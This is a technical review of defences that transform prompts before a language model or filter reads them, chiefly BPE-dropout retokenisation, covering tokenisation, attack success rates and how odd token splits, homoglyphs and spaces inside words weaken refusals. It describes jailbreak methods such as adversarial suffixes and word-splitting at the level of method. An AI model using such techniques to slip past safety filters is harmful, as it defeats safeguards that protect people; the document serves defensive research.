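# Defending language models by transforming the prompt, and why disguised characters can survive

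## How a model reads a prompt, and what jailbreaks exploit

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes which piece of text is likely to come next, and the software around it adds that piece to the prompt and runs the model again. Companies that offer such models as chat assistants train them to refuse some requests. Many also run a filter, a separate check that can block a prompt or an answer. A jailbreak prompt is written to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse.

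Some defences alter the prompt before the model or the filter processes it. A defender can split the text into different units, delete or swap characters at random, have another model reword the text, or replace odd characters with ordinary ones. These changes are meant to stop the jailbreak from working while still letting ordinary requests through. How likely they are to succeed depends on the steps that turn typed text into the model's input, since both the defences and many of the attacks work there.

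### From characters to tokens

OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* uses the sentence "tiktoken is great!" to demonstrate the company's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into the units a model handles. Unicode, the international standard for characters, assigns each character a number called a code point, so the sentence's 18 characters, counting spaces, are held in memory as 18 numbers. The "a" in "great" is number 97, usually written U+0061. The Unicode Standard contains 1,114,112 code points.

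Code points identify characters, not their shapes on the screen. Under the rules in the Unicode Standard's *General Structure*, letters of different scripts are different characters even when they look the same. The Cyrillic "а" therefore has its own number, 1072, as listed in UnicodeFYI's *LATIN SMALL LETTER A vs CYRILLIC SMALL LETTER A*, though most readers could not tell it from the Latin "a". Such look-alikes are called homoglyphs. The common format UTF-8 stores each character in one to four bytes, using one for the Latin "a" and two for the Cyrillic. Replacing the Latin "a" in "great" with the Cyrillic one leaves the sentence looking the same but makes it one byte longer, for a total of 19.

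The tokeniser then groups the bytes into tokens, pieces of text that are often parts of words. With the encoding for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the sentence becomes six: "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!". Spaces usually go with the word that follows. What the model receives is the list 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212, 0, in which each number is just a token's place in the vocabulary. (OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives four characters per token as a rule of thumb for English. This sentence has three, thanks to its invented first word.)

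From these numbers, plus a few tokens that mark whose turn it is in the chat, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats until the model produces an end signal. The probability of a whole sequence of tokens v₁ … vₘ is the product of the steps:

p(v₁, …, vₘ) = p(v₁) × p(v₂ | v₁) × … × p(vₘ | v₁, …, vₘ₋₁)

Finally, the tokeniser turns the chosen numbers back into characters for the user to read. The model never handled the letters themselves. If the "a" in "great" had been Cyrillic, the token " great" could not have appeared in the list, because its bytes would not have been in the text.

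### How byte-pair encoding builds a word

Most current models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding, an old compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to splitting words. The learning stage starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. This produces an ordered list of merges. To split a new text, the tokeniser breaks it into characters and applies the merges in order.

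Sennrich and colleagues give a toy case with a dictionary of four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". A dot marks the end of a word. The word "lower" is not in the dictionary, but the four merges in their example build it from familiar pieces:

| Merge | "lower" afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | l o w e r · |
| r and · | l o w e r· |
| l and o | lo w e r· |
| lo and w | low e r· |
| e and r· | low er· |

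Tokenisers today usually start from bytes rather than characters and learn many thousands of merges, but the procedure is the same. Because the merges are applied in a fixed order, every string has exactly one standard tokenisation, which papers call canonical. It may not be the split a person would choose, or even the one with the longest pieces. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes examples from GPT-2's tokeniser, which splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", although "Th" and "ing" are both tokens.

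So the vocabulary allows many splits that the procedure never produces. *Adversarial Tokenization*, by Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, shows every split of the word "cat" with a space in front. The string has four characters with three gaps between them, and each gap can be cut or left uncut. Every piece that can result is in the vocabulary, so there are eight valid splits. The number of splits grows exponentially with the length of the string. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, by Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), calculates that its own abstract has more than 10²⁶⁷ splits under the tokeniser of Meta's Llama 2.

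A list of tokens v is the standard split of its text exactly when decoding it and re-encoding the result returns the same list, τ(κ(v)) = v, where τ is the tokeniser's encoding step and κ is decoding back to text. Encoding a string x and then decoding it always recovers the original, κ(τ(x)) = x. In GPT-2's vocabulary, the tokens "t" and "he" have the numbers 83 and 258. Together they decode to "the", which encodes to the single number 1169, so the pair is not the standard split.

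This matters because models are normally trained only on text in its standard tokenisation. Some developers randomly skip merges during training, a technique called BPE-dropout, but this is uncommon. A model usually gives the standard split nearly all of a string's probability, but not always. Geh, Zhang and colleagues found that Google's Gemma gave about 47 per cent of the probability of "tongueless" to its standard split and about 52 per cent to "tongue" plus "less". Because all the splits spell the same text, an experimenter can change the split without changing the wording. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) uses this to compare standard, random and character-by-character splits of identical strings.

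### Refusals, and filters with their own tokenisers

Developers teach refusal after the main training, using example answers and human or automated judgements about which of two answers is better. The model then usually responds to a harmful request with some variant of "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." No separate rule inside the model triggers this refusal. *Adversarial Tokenization*, by Geh and colleagues, describes the training as moving probability from harmful answers to harmless ones, with the shift centred on the standard tokenisation of the request. On that account, refusal is a learned tendency tied to the kinds of token sequence used in safety training, and it may weaken on sequences unlike them.

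A filter is often a smaller model with a different tokeniser, so it can receive the same characters in different pieces. Even OpenAI's own encodings split words differently. The two older ones in OpenAI's comparison keep "establishment" whole inside "antidisestablishmentarianism", while a later one cuts it into "establish" and "ment", and the one for GPT-4o cuts it into "est" and "ablishment". Tokenisers from unrelated model families differ more. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) took 100 random token sequences from DeBERTa, a model family common in small classifiers, and encoded them again with the tokeniser of Llama Guard, Meta's filter model. On average, 20 tokens became about 35. Ordinary sentences would probably fragment less than these random sequences, but jailbreak prompts are often not written in normal prose.

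A filter may not recognise a word that breaks into rare fragments, even when the model still recovers it. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes a "hardened tokenization mechanism" in Meta's PromptGuard 2 filter, meant to counter fragmentation and tricks with spaces. Mismatched tokenization can also help the defender. *Online Shift Detection* suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that differing token boundaries are one reason strings optimised against one classifier fail against one from another family.

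### What a jailbreak depends on

A defender who plans to alter the prompt can usefully sort jailbreaks by what must survive the alteration for the attack to work.

An adversarial suffix depends on its exact tokens and their order. An optimiser tries strings against a model to find one, usually gibberish, that makes the model less likely to refuse when the string is added after a request. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested defences against 20-token suffixes and allowed the attacker up to 513,000 model evaluations to optimise them.

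Other jailbreaks depend on framing the request as part of a story, a hypothetical case or an appeal for help. The words and tokens are ordinary. The framing works through its meaning, so it remains when the prompt is reworded.

Character-level disguises change how a word is written so that a filter misses it but the model can still recover it. Replacing the Latin "a" in "great" with a Cyrillic "а" is about the smallest possible change. Drawing a word in large letters made of many small characters is a much bulkier one. People can also combine methods. A fictional framing that contains one disguised word works only if both the story and the disguise survive the transformation of the prompt.

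A useful transformation T destroys what the attack depends on and keeps what the model needs to answer an honest request. The model should answer T(x) about as well as x when x is an honest prompt, and T(a) should no longer produce the harmful answer when a is a jailbreak prompt. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, since T could leave every prompt unchanged to meet the first or delete every prompt to meet the second.

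Paraphrasing seems well suited to stopping adversarial suffixes. "What is the capital of Peru?" keeps its meaning when reworded, while a tuned string of gibberish probably stops working, as Jain and colleagues hoped. But some honest requests also depend on their exact characters. If a rewriter silently corrects "recieve", the model can't properly answer a question about whether "recieve" is spelled correctly, and the problem is worse for code.

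Transforming the prompt mostly loses its advantage against framing, because framing and honest requests both depend on meaning. Unless a transformation removes the story and states only the request, disrupting the fiction in a jailbreak will also disrupt a novelist's prompt. Disguised characters need a different defence, because splitting the text into smaller tokens leaves a Cyrillic letter Cyrillic. The defender has to restore the Latin letter without garbling the prompts of people who write in Russian. Normalisation aims to do this by replacing variant characters with one standard form.

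### Where the transformation sits

Many filters work as gates. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) defines a gate as a classifier that either blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged. A defender can therefore transform the prompt before it reaches the filter, the model, or both.

If only the filter reads the transformed copy of a prompt, the model still answers the user's original words. A clumsy rewrite can then make the filter block a harmless prompt or miss a harmful one, but it can't spoil the model's answer. This seems the lowest-risk place to experiment.

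If the transformation is applied only to the model's input, the filter checks a different text from the one the model receives. This order is plainly bad when the transformation restores disguised characters. The filter misses a disguised word, the transformation restores it to plain text, and only the model's refusal training can then stop it. Applying the transformation before both the filter and the model gives them the same characters, but any damage to an honest prompt then affects the answer.

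Retokenisation, which splits the same text into different and usually smaller tokens, is harder to fit into this scheme. Because the characters do not change, the new split exists only in one component's vocabulary. A defender who wants to retokenise the prompt for both the filter and the model has to do so separately for each.

A defense at any of these positions can't help with material that never passes through it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* sent the same harmful requests once as text and once as plain writing in a picture, with the line "Answer the question shown in the image." In the picture version, a text filter or any transformation of the text would receive only that harmless line.

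### Measures and attackers

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer judged harmful. It varies widely between target models. The suffixes that Jain and colleagues tested succeeded 96 per cent of the time on the open model Guanaco-7B and 4 per cent on ChatGLM-6B, so a low rate with a defence in place means little without the rate for the same model undefended. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, the target model refused most of the requests without any filter. Attacks succeeded 3 and 6 per cent of the time in the two conditions, which left little room for any filter to show an improvement, so the study instead reported the share of prompts that the filter blocked.

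Refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines. A high rate is good on harmful prompts but bad on honest ones. Subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the attack success rate, because the model can answer a harmful prompt without helping the attacker. This matters especially for transformations, which can garble a prompt so much that the model answers a different question. Geh and colleagues note in *Adversarial Tokenization* that automated judges often miss such cases. The researchers score answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, a grading method that also considers whether the answer addresses the request.

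Loss of usefulness is the drop in performance on ordinary prompts that a defence causes, through either worse answers or wrongful blocks. Jain and colleagues tried a filter that rejected improbable-looking text. It caught essentially all the standard suffix attacks, but it also flagged an average of 6 to 9 per cent of ordinary prompts, depending on the version. They judged that rate untenable for a system that simply drops flagged prompts.

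Each of these numbers rests on an assumption about how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows every part of the defence and the models, including the parameters, which are the learned values that determine what a model computes. A grey-box attacker does not know key parts, such as the parameters or the filter. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read the responses. These labels are coarse, and *Online Shift Detection* further distinguishes knowing which model is acting as the monitor from being able to compute with that model's parameters.

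Jain and colleagues also limit how much computation the attacker can use, because they consider a defence worth having if it makes attacks require far more computation, even if it can be broken. They regard white-box robustness as only an aspiration. Someone who has a model's parameters can fine-tune away its refusals and doesn't need a jailbreak.

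## Splitting the text into different tokens

Retokenisation is the mildest change a defender can make to a prompt, since it keeps the user's wording. Defenders usually choose the smaller tokens with BPE-dropout. *BPE-Dropout* (2019), by Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, introduced the method to train better translation systems, not to prevent jailbreaks.

### How BPE-dropout works

BPE-dropout adds a random draw to the merging procedure of byte-pair encoding. For a chosen probability p, called the dropout rate, the tokeniser does the following:

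1. Split the word into characters.
2. List every merge that could join two neighbouring pieces.
3. Cross each merge off the list with probability p. If the same pair occurs twice in the word, draw separately for each occurrence.
4. If any merges remain on the list, apply the one with the highest priority and return to step 2. If none remain, stop.

At p = 0 this is the standard tokenisation, and at p = 1 every word falls apart into characters.

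The word "lower" from the toy dictionary of Sennrich and colleagues shows what a skipped merge does. The four merges, in order of priority, are r and ·, l and o, lo and w, e and r·. With nothing skipped they produce two tokens, "low" and "er·". One unlucky run at p above zero might go like this:

| Round | Merges available | Crossed off | "lower" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r and ·; l and o | none | l o w e r· |
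| 2 | l and o; e and r· | l and o | l o w er· |
| 3 | l and o | l and o | l o w er· (stop) |

The model now receives four tokens for the same five letters. The merge of l and o came back in round 3 after the draw had removed it in round 2. Had it survived the second draw, the word could still have reached its standard split, so one skip often only changes the order of the merges. Working through every order gives the probability that "lower" still ends as "low" and "er·":

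(1 − p)⁴ × (1 + p) × (1 + 2p)

That is about 87 per cent at p = 0.1, 69 per cent at 0.2, 33 per cent at 0.4 and less than 1 per cent at 0.8.

With dropout, a longer word can also go through merges that the standard procedure never makes for it. In an example from Provilkov and colleagues, the standard procedure turns "unrelated" into a single token in eight merges without ever forming "relate". One of their runs with dropout ends with the tokens "u", "n", "relate" and "d".

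Provilkov and colleagues used dropout during training, usually at p = 0.1, so that a model would be trained on many splits of each word, and switched it off when the model was in use. The jailbreak defence does the reverse, giving random splits to a model that was trained mostly on standard ones. This kind of mismatch can harm performance. When Provilkov and colleagues trained models at high dropout rates, on text split almost into single characters, the models could not translate text in its standard split.

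### Why a tuned suffix should break

The optimiser behind an adversarial suffix looks for tokens v₁ … v₂₀ that make a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is", as probable as possible:

p(opening | request, v₁, …, v₂₀)

Every part of that calculation depends on the exact tokens. The model has a separate set of learned values for each token in its vocabulary, so it uses different values for "low" as one token than for "l", "o" and "w" as three. Splitting the word also moves every later token two places along. The optimiser kept the suffix because it scored well when split into tokens one way, without testing it under other splits.

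Splitting should disrupt ordinary words less. Jain and colleagues give the example of breaking "studying" into "study" and "ing". They expected little damage to harmless prompts, because training data already contains many misspellings and chopped-up text that produce broken tokens.

Ten words like "lower" make 20 tokens. As a rough estimate, the chance that all ten words keep their standard split is about 2.4 per cent at a dropout rate of p = 0.2 and 1 in 72,000 at p = 0.4. Real suffixes differ from this simplified example because some of their tokens are single characters that cannot break and others are long pieces that break easily. Still, if an attack needed all 20 tokens intact, a dropout rate of 0.4 should stop it nearly every time.

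### New tokens or added spaces

A defender can change how a prompt is split by editing either its list of tokens or the text itself, and these are different defences. Editing the token list leaves every character in place. For example, the model might receive the numbers for "l", "o", "w" and "er", which still decode to "lower".

Writing the split into the text with spaces turns "lower" into "l o w er". The tokeniser then encodes this new string in its standard way, usually attaching each space to the piece after it. The added spaces can change the meaning, as when "nowhere" becomes "now here", or make a password, file name or line of code incorrect. Any later filter also receives the altered characters.

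A defender who can reach the model only through a text interface has only one option, which is to add spaces. If the defender picks a non-standard list of tokens v, the interface accepts only its text, κ(v), and the provider's tokeniser encodes that text again. The model therefore receives τ(κ(v)), the standard split. Changing the tokens without changing the text requires control over the software that feeds the model. The provider has that control, as does anyone running an open model on their own machines, but a company that builds a product on someone else's chat service normally doesn't.

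Results for one version therefore don't apply to the other. Anyone reusing published code for this defence should check whether it outputs token numbers or a string with gaps.

### The first test

Jain and colleagues tried BPE-dropout as a jailbreak defence in 2023. They optimised 20-token suffixes for 500 steps against two open models at once, Vicuna-7B (version 1.1) and Guanaco-7B. They also tested Falcon-7B-Instruct because it has a different vocabulary, though they didn't use it in the optimisation. They used dropout rates of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and averaged four runs because the splits are random.

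The best rate for Vicuna and Guanaco was 0.4. In one example, Vicuna complied with a harmful request when the prompt was split in the standard way, but refused at 0.4. At 0.8, it replied that it was not sure what the user was asking.

The table below shows the attack success rates at 0 and 0.4. The spaced-character suffix is the paper's adaptive attack, and the last column shows the rate for harmful requests with no suffix.

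| Model | Dropout rate | Original suffix | Spaced-character suffix | No suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Vicuna | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Guanaco | 0 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Guanaco | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Falcon | 0 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Falcon | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The defence helped on the two models that the suffix was built for, but about half of the attacks still worked. That is hard to square with the idea that a suffix depends on its exact tokens. At a rate of 0.4 hardly any suffix can have reached the model whole, yet on Vicuna the damaged suffixes still raised the success rate by 41 percentage points over no suffix. On Guanaco they added 19. Apparently a suffix can lose a good part of its tokens and keep some of its effect. (The no-suffix rate on Vicuna also rises with dropout, because unusual splits weaken refusals, and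 this limits how far retokenisation can push the attack down.)

The attack's success rate on Falcon rose from 0.70 to 0.78, though the paper's text describes it as unchanged. The last column suggests that this was not a failure of the defence. Falcon answered 78 per cent of the harmful requests with no suffix and no dropout, so the suffix had no effect that retokenisation could undo.

The defence also made the models' answers to honest users worse. Jain and colleagues measured this with AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary instructions that reports how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. At a dropout rate of 0.4, the win rate fell from 54.41 to 47.64 per cent on Vicuna and from 53.23 to 48.94 per cent on Guanaco. They call this "degraded but not completely destroyed", which seems fair, but it is a noticeable loss for a defence that lets half the attacks through.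 Paraphrasing did far better against the same Vicuna suffixes.

For the adaptive attack, Jain and colleagues built suffixes entirely from single characters separated by spaces, which leaves dropout very little to split. This restriction made the attack ineffective on Vicuna, where the spaced suffix did no better under dropout than no suffix. On Guanaco it reached 0.50, about the same as the original suffix under dropout. They conclude that the adaptive attack is no improvement, although it did slightly better on Falcon alone, at 0.81 against 0.78.

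On Guanaco, dropout cut the spaced suffix's success rate from 0.77 to 0.50, even though the suffix was already in tiny pieces. Tokenisers often join a letter to the space before it, and dropout can split the two. Dropout also splits the harmful request itself, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

A larger limitation is that the optimiser ran with dropout switched off. The attacker anticipated the general form of the defence but never optimised the suffix against it, so the test covers only a weak kind of adaptive attacker. The test also didn't cover an attacker who sends the same prompt several times. If each attempt draws a new split, a suffix that fails once may succeed on the next try. A defender could prevent this by deriving the random split from the prompt, so that identical text is always split the same way, but a trivial edit to the prompt would still produce a new split.

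### Which dropout rate later studies used

In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) propose a defence that steers the first words of an answer towards refusal, and compare it with six others, including retokenisation. For retokenisation, they set the dropout rate to 0.2 "according to" Jain and colleagues. But Jain and colleagues tried several rates, including 0.2, and found that 0.4 worked best on Vicuna and Guanaco. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) follows *SafeDecoding* in using 0.2 and repeats the mistake by describing that rate as Jain and colleagues' recommendation.

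These comparisons validly measure retokenisation at 0.2, but they do not show how the defence performs at its best known setting. For suffix attacks on Vicuna, they probably understate the defence and so make the new method look better by comparison. The bias is less clear elsewhere, because Jain and colleagues chose 0.4 for one kind of attack on two models, and a higher rate makes a model less useful and weakens its refusals further. On Llama 2, or against a jailbreak that works through a story, 0.4 might have done worse than 0.2. A fair comparison would test several rates for each model and report the usefulness lost at each.

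The dropout rate also can't explain all the differences between studies. At 0.2, Xu and colleagues cut the success rate of suffix attacks on Vicuna from 100 to 42 per cent, a larger reduction than Jain and colleagues got at 0.4. Xu's team built separate suffixes for each model from 50 harmful requests and scored the replies by keyword, so the two results can't be combined to show how the dropout rate affects attack success.

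Even a correctly copied rate may not mean the same thing in another language. Provilkov and colleagues found that p = 0.1 made text in languages such as English and French about 1.25 times longer in tokens. In Chinese and Japanese they needed p = 0.6 for the same increase. A defender who serves several languages would do better to fix the increase in length and choose p for each language to match. (The notation is another trap. All three jailbreak papers write that they drop "p%" of merges and then give p as a fraction. Someone who took 0.2 per cent literally would leave almost every word alone.)

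### What the later results show

The *SafeDecoding* comparison covers more kinds of attack than Jain and colleagues tested. GCG is the same suffix optimiser. AutoDAN mutates jailbreak templates written by people, PAIR uses one model to revise the prompt that attacks another, and DeepInception is a fixed template that wraps the request in fiction. Each cell below gives the attack success rate and then the average harm score that GPT-4 assigned to the replies, from 1 (no harm) to 5.

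| Attack | Vicuna | Vicuna, retokenised | Llama 2 | Llama 2, retokenised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100%, 4.70 | 42%, 1.58 | 32%, 2.48 | 2%, 1.00 |
| AutoDAN | 88%, 4.92 | 76%, 2.62 | 2%, 1.08 | 10%, 1.14 |
| PAIR | 88%, 4.66 | 76%, 3.76 | 18%, 1.18 | 20%, 1.16 |
| DeepInception | 100%, 3.62 | 100%, 3.16 | 10%, 1.18 | 40%, 1.16 |

The pattern is roughly what the theory predicts. Retokenisation does most against the suffix and much less against attacks that work through meaning.

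The success rates can mislead, however, because Xu and colleagues count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. Under DeepInception, Llama 2's rate quadruples while its harm score stays near the bottom of the scale. Most of the additional successes must therefore be harmless replies, perhaps ones that don't address the question. With AutoDAN on Vicuna, the success rate understates the improvement, falling by only 12 points while the harm score nearly halves.

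The defence's clearest advantage is that it adds little delay. It raised the average time per generated token by 3 to 4 per cent, whereas paraphrasing with a second model roughly doubled that time. But it also lengthens prompts, so they take up more of the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once.

*LightDefense* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports results for retokenisation against five jailbreaks that match those in *SafeDecoding* to the last digit, on both models and both measures, so the two sets should count as the same evidence. Its new results come from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Retokenisation lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 92 to 70 per cent on Vicuna but raised it from 12 to 36 per cent on Llama 2, which had refused well without it. The share of safe prompts answered fell by only about two percentage points on each model,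 but that measure counts anything other than a refusal as an answer, so a reply to a misread question would still count.

Vicuna and Llama 2 both date from 2023. The broadest evidence on newer models comes from *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, in which Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested 59 small models from 15 families, including versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, with 70 harmful questions. A trained classifier judged whether each reply was harmful, which avoids the keyword problem. Retokenisation was among the strongest of the four prompt defences tested. It reduced the average success rate to nearly 0.2 for most of the 11 attacks it was tested against. Some model families remained exposed, with success rates still between 0.2 and 0.6 for StableLM models.

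Such broad success is a little suspicious, because splitting tokens should not disturb a persuasive story, and on Vicuna it mostly didn't. Wang and colleagues examined the replies and found that retokenisation was damaging the models' understanding of the prompts. For example, MobiLlama-1B-Chat misread "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave an irrelevant, harmless answer. This counts as a successful defence, but the same confusion would spoil an honest question about protecting a bank account. Wang and colleagues warn that legitimate users could suffer in this way.

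If retokenisation works largely by confusing the model, it will probably protect more capable models less, because they are better at putting broken words back together. The results of attacks on undefended models offer limited support for this. AutoDAN succeeded 34.3 per cent of the time on the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 and 61.4 per cent on the 1.7-billion-parameter version, and Wang and colleagues attribute the general pattern to larger models' better grasp of elaborate prompts. On a large model, retokenisation might then interfere less with honest users' requests but also stop fewer attacks. These experiments can't settle the question, because even the two larger models that Wang and colleagues included as baselines have only 12 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial assistants are thought to have.

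## How unusual token splits weaken refusals

Wang and colleagues found that some small models misread retokenised prompts and so gave irrelevant, harmless answers. Defenders should worry more that a model may read the retokenised prompt correctly and answer a request it would have refused under the usual tokenisation.

When Jain and colleagues sent harmful requests without an attack suffix, BPE-dropout at a rate of 0.4 raised Vicuna's share of harmful answers from 0.06 to 0.11. This is an early hint that unusual token splits weaken refusals, but it is weak evidence by itself, since Guanaco's rate barely rose and Falcon's fell. However, Vicuna was the only one of the three models that refused nearly everything to begin with, so it had the most room for refusals to drop.

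### How much models still understand

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, keeping the text of the questions unchanged but splitting it into tokens differently. (Instruction tuning is training on example instructions and good answers, after the main training on general text.) They compared the standard split with a split into single characters and with a random split drawn from all those finer than the standard. The table shows the average share of its score with the standard split that each model kept.

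| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The paper's main figures, 93.4 and 90.8 per cent, are for the best of the three models. OLMo 2 did much worse on some tests. For example, its score on easy school science questions fell from 85.4 to 48.4 per cent under random splits. The models with higher standard scores also retained more of their performance, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models are generally more robust. Three models are too few to establish that, but the pattern fits the suspicion that retokenisation confuses capable models less.

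All three models kept more of their performance when writing out an answer than when picking an option. Zheng and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because the models write in standard tokens even after an oddly split question, so more of the text they are continuing looks normal as the answer grows. When the team varied the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.9, average performance fell as the splits became finer and the prompt grew longer in tokens.

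Unusual splits improved performance on a few tasks. Llama 3.1 8B picked the right description of a piece of code 82.9 per cent of the time when it received the question character by character, compared with 68.6 per cent with the normal split. Its accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent when the digits were grouped in threes from the right, the way people place commas.

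### Where this robustness comes from

Zheng and colleagues attribute the robustness to instruction tuning. They took two model families with public versions from several stages of training and gave each version instructions split into characters. The versions with only the main training produced near-gibberish, with at best about 32 per cent of words among the 10,000 most common in English. One such model, asked for a recipe to serve to guests, wrote about having guests at home but misspelled most of the words. The instruction-tuned versions answered in normal English.

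To find out which part of instruction tuning mattered, the team trained a small Llama model and changed one thing at a time. With ordinary instruction tuning, 79 per cent of the model's words were common English ones. Without the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, this fell to 7 per cent. When the team kept the markers but replaced each instruction with the opening of a text for the model to continue, the figure was 18 per cent. The model apparently has to learn that the prompt is somebody else's text, which it should answer and not imitate.

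Two further tests on Llama 3.1 8B support this reading. The version without instruction tuning repeated an oddly split word correctly 90.8 per cent of the time and the tuned version 92.0 per cent, so both recognised the words. But when they had to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other was only split oddly, they scored 48.2 and 55.8 per cent, close to guessing. An unusual split seems to affect these models much as a typing error would, and instruction tuning adds the habit of answering cleanly anyway.

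None of these tests involved a harmful request. They show that the ability to answer carries over to unusual splits, but not whether the tendency to refuse does too.

### Refusal at a distance from the standard split

Geh and colleagues measured both on Llama 3 with one billion parameters, Gemma 2 with two billion and OLMo 2 with seven billion. They defined a new split's distance from the standard one as the number of tokens that appear only in the new split. Splitting "low" and "er·" into "l", "o", "w" and "er·" gives a distance of 3, because "l", "o" and "w" are new.

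To test understanding, they wrote 15 multiple-choice questions and sampled 128 splits of each question at every distance from the standard split. Accuracy fell gradually as the distance grew.

For refusal, they used a single harmful request, with 16 splits at each distance and 32 answers to each split, scored with StrongREJECT. The standard split tended to get the lowest scores, meaning the most refusals or useless answers. Scores rose with distance. On Llama 3 they later fell again, while on OLMo 2 they seemed to keep rising. Geh and colleagues think that loss of meaning explains the difference. A harmful answer needs a split far enough from the standard to avoid a refusal but close enough for the model to understand the request, and OLMo 2 held on to the meaning for longer. (OLMo 2 was the least robust model in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, but there the Llama model had eight billion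 parameters.)

One request can't show how general these curves are. It does make a clean test of the split itself, because the wording never changed.

Geh and colleagues attribute the gap between understanding and refusal to the amount of training. The main training uses so much text that a word's meaning spreads to many of its possible splits, while safety training is a small adjustment afterwards. That seems partly right, but amount can't be the full explanation, because instruction tuning is also small next to the main training, and the habit of answering fluently transfers very well to unusually split text. Perhaps refusal transfers less well because it requires the model to connect particular words with danger, whereas the model can answer fluently whatever state the question is in.

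### Broken words and the first token of an answer

*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) studies how refusals weaken when a user breaks up words in the text itself, mainly by adding spaces inside them. Tokenisers normally split text at spaces before merging pieces into tokens, so "gar dening" cannot contain the token " gardening".

The study measures refusal at the first token of the answer. Before a model picks a token, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. Li and colleagues compare typical openings of a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", with typical openings of a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here":

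gap = highest logit among refusal openings − highest logit among compliant openings

A positive gap counts as a refusal. The team tested 50 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, on five open models with four to eight billion parameters. Before spaces were added, the gap was positive for 41 to 50 requests per model, or 238 cases in all. Adding spaces made it negative in 209 of those cases, with rates ranging from 80 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 100 per cent for Gemma 3 4B.

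Li and colleagues chose the positions of the spaces to reduce the gap, so these rates apply to a determined attacker. On Qwen 3 4B, random positions flipped the gap at a rate of 29 per cent with 20 tries per prompt, compared with 86 per cent for the chosen positions. The lower figure is a better guide to what a defender's own random splitting might do, though still a rough one.

**How many flips led to harm.** A model can open with "Here" and then say nothing dangerous. The study's main figure, that 48 per cent of the flipped answers were "genuinely harmful", includes answers that only partly addressed the request. Of 167 flipped answers from four of the five models, an automated judge rated 30 as harmful (18 per cent), 50 as partly addressing the request with significant caveats (30 per cent) and 87 as not harmful. The combined rate for the first two categories ranged from 29 per cent on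 Qwen 3 4B to 65 per cent on Mistral 7B. The judge received only the first 300 characters of each answer, so it could miss harm that came later or count an answer that seemed to start complying but never became harmful.

Mistral's rate is especially hard to interpret. Its gap was positive on all 50 unaltered requests, so the study counts all 50 as refused. But Mistral refused only 52 of 100 HarmBench requests in a separate check, so it might have given many of its harmful answers even without the added spaces.

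That check tested whether the gap is a good measure of refusal. Across four models, a randomly chosen refused request had a larger gap than a randomly chosen answered one about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The figure was 98 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B but only 66 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the gap is a fair proxy for refusal on only some models.

Li and colleagues argue that refusals weaken because the words that signal danger are split. They made single-letter substitutions at every position in the requests, about 520,000 in total across four models. Every substitution changed the tokens, but only 13 to 25 per cent moved the gap by more than one point, and the sensitive positions were mostly in the dangerous words. On Qwen 3 4B, unusual Unicode characters that added tokens without splitting those words had less than half the effect of spaces that split them.

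They also altered one word at a time, with up to 200 attempts per request on six models. When they counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, altering a dangerous word succeeded more often than altering a neutral one on every model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 40.9 and 13.3 per cent. When a judge looked for actual harm, the advantage remained on four models but disappeared on Mistral and on Qwen 2.5 72B, by far the largest model in the study. Altering a dangerous word may often produce a confused reply that contains neither a refusal nor anything harmful.

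These experiments can't fully separate the effect of token splits from that of spelling, because each one altered the text. Zheng and colleagues found that models confuse odd splits with misspellings, which suggests that the two work in similar ways, but that is still an inference. The direct evidence on splits alone is the small effect on Vicuna and the work of Geh and colleagues, who also tested three sets of harmful requests without changing the wording. On these sets, splits chosen to avoid refusals raised the average StrongREJECT score of all three models. Llama 3's score on one set rose from 0.023 to 0.275. These scores measure what a determined attacker can achieve, not the effect of a defender's random splits.

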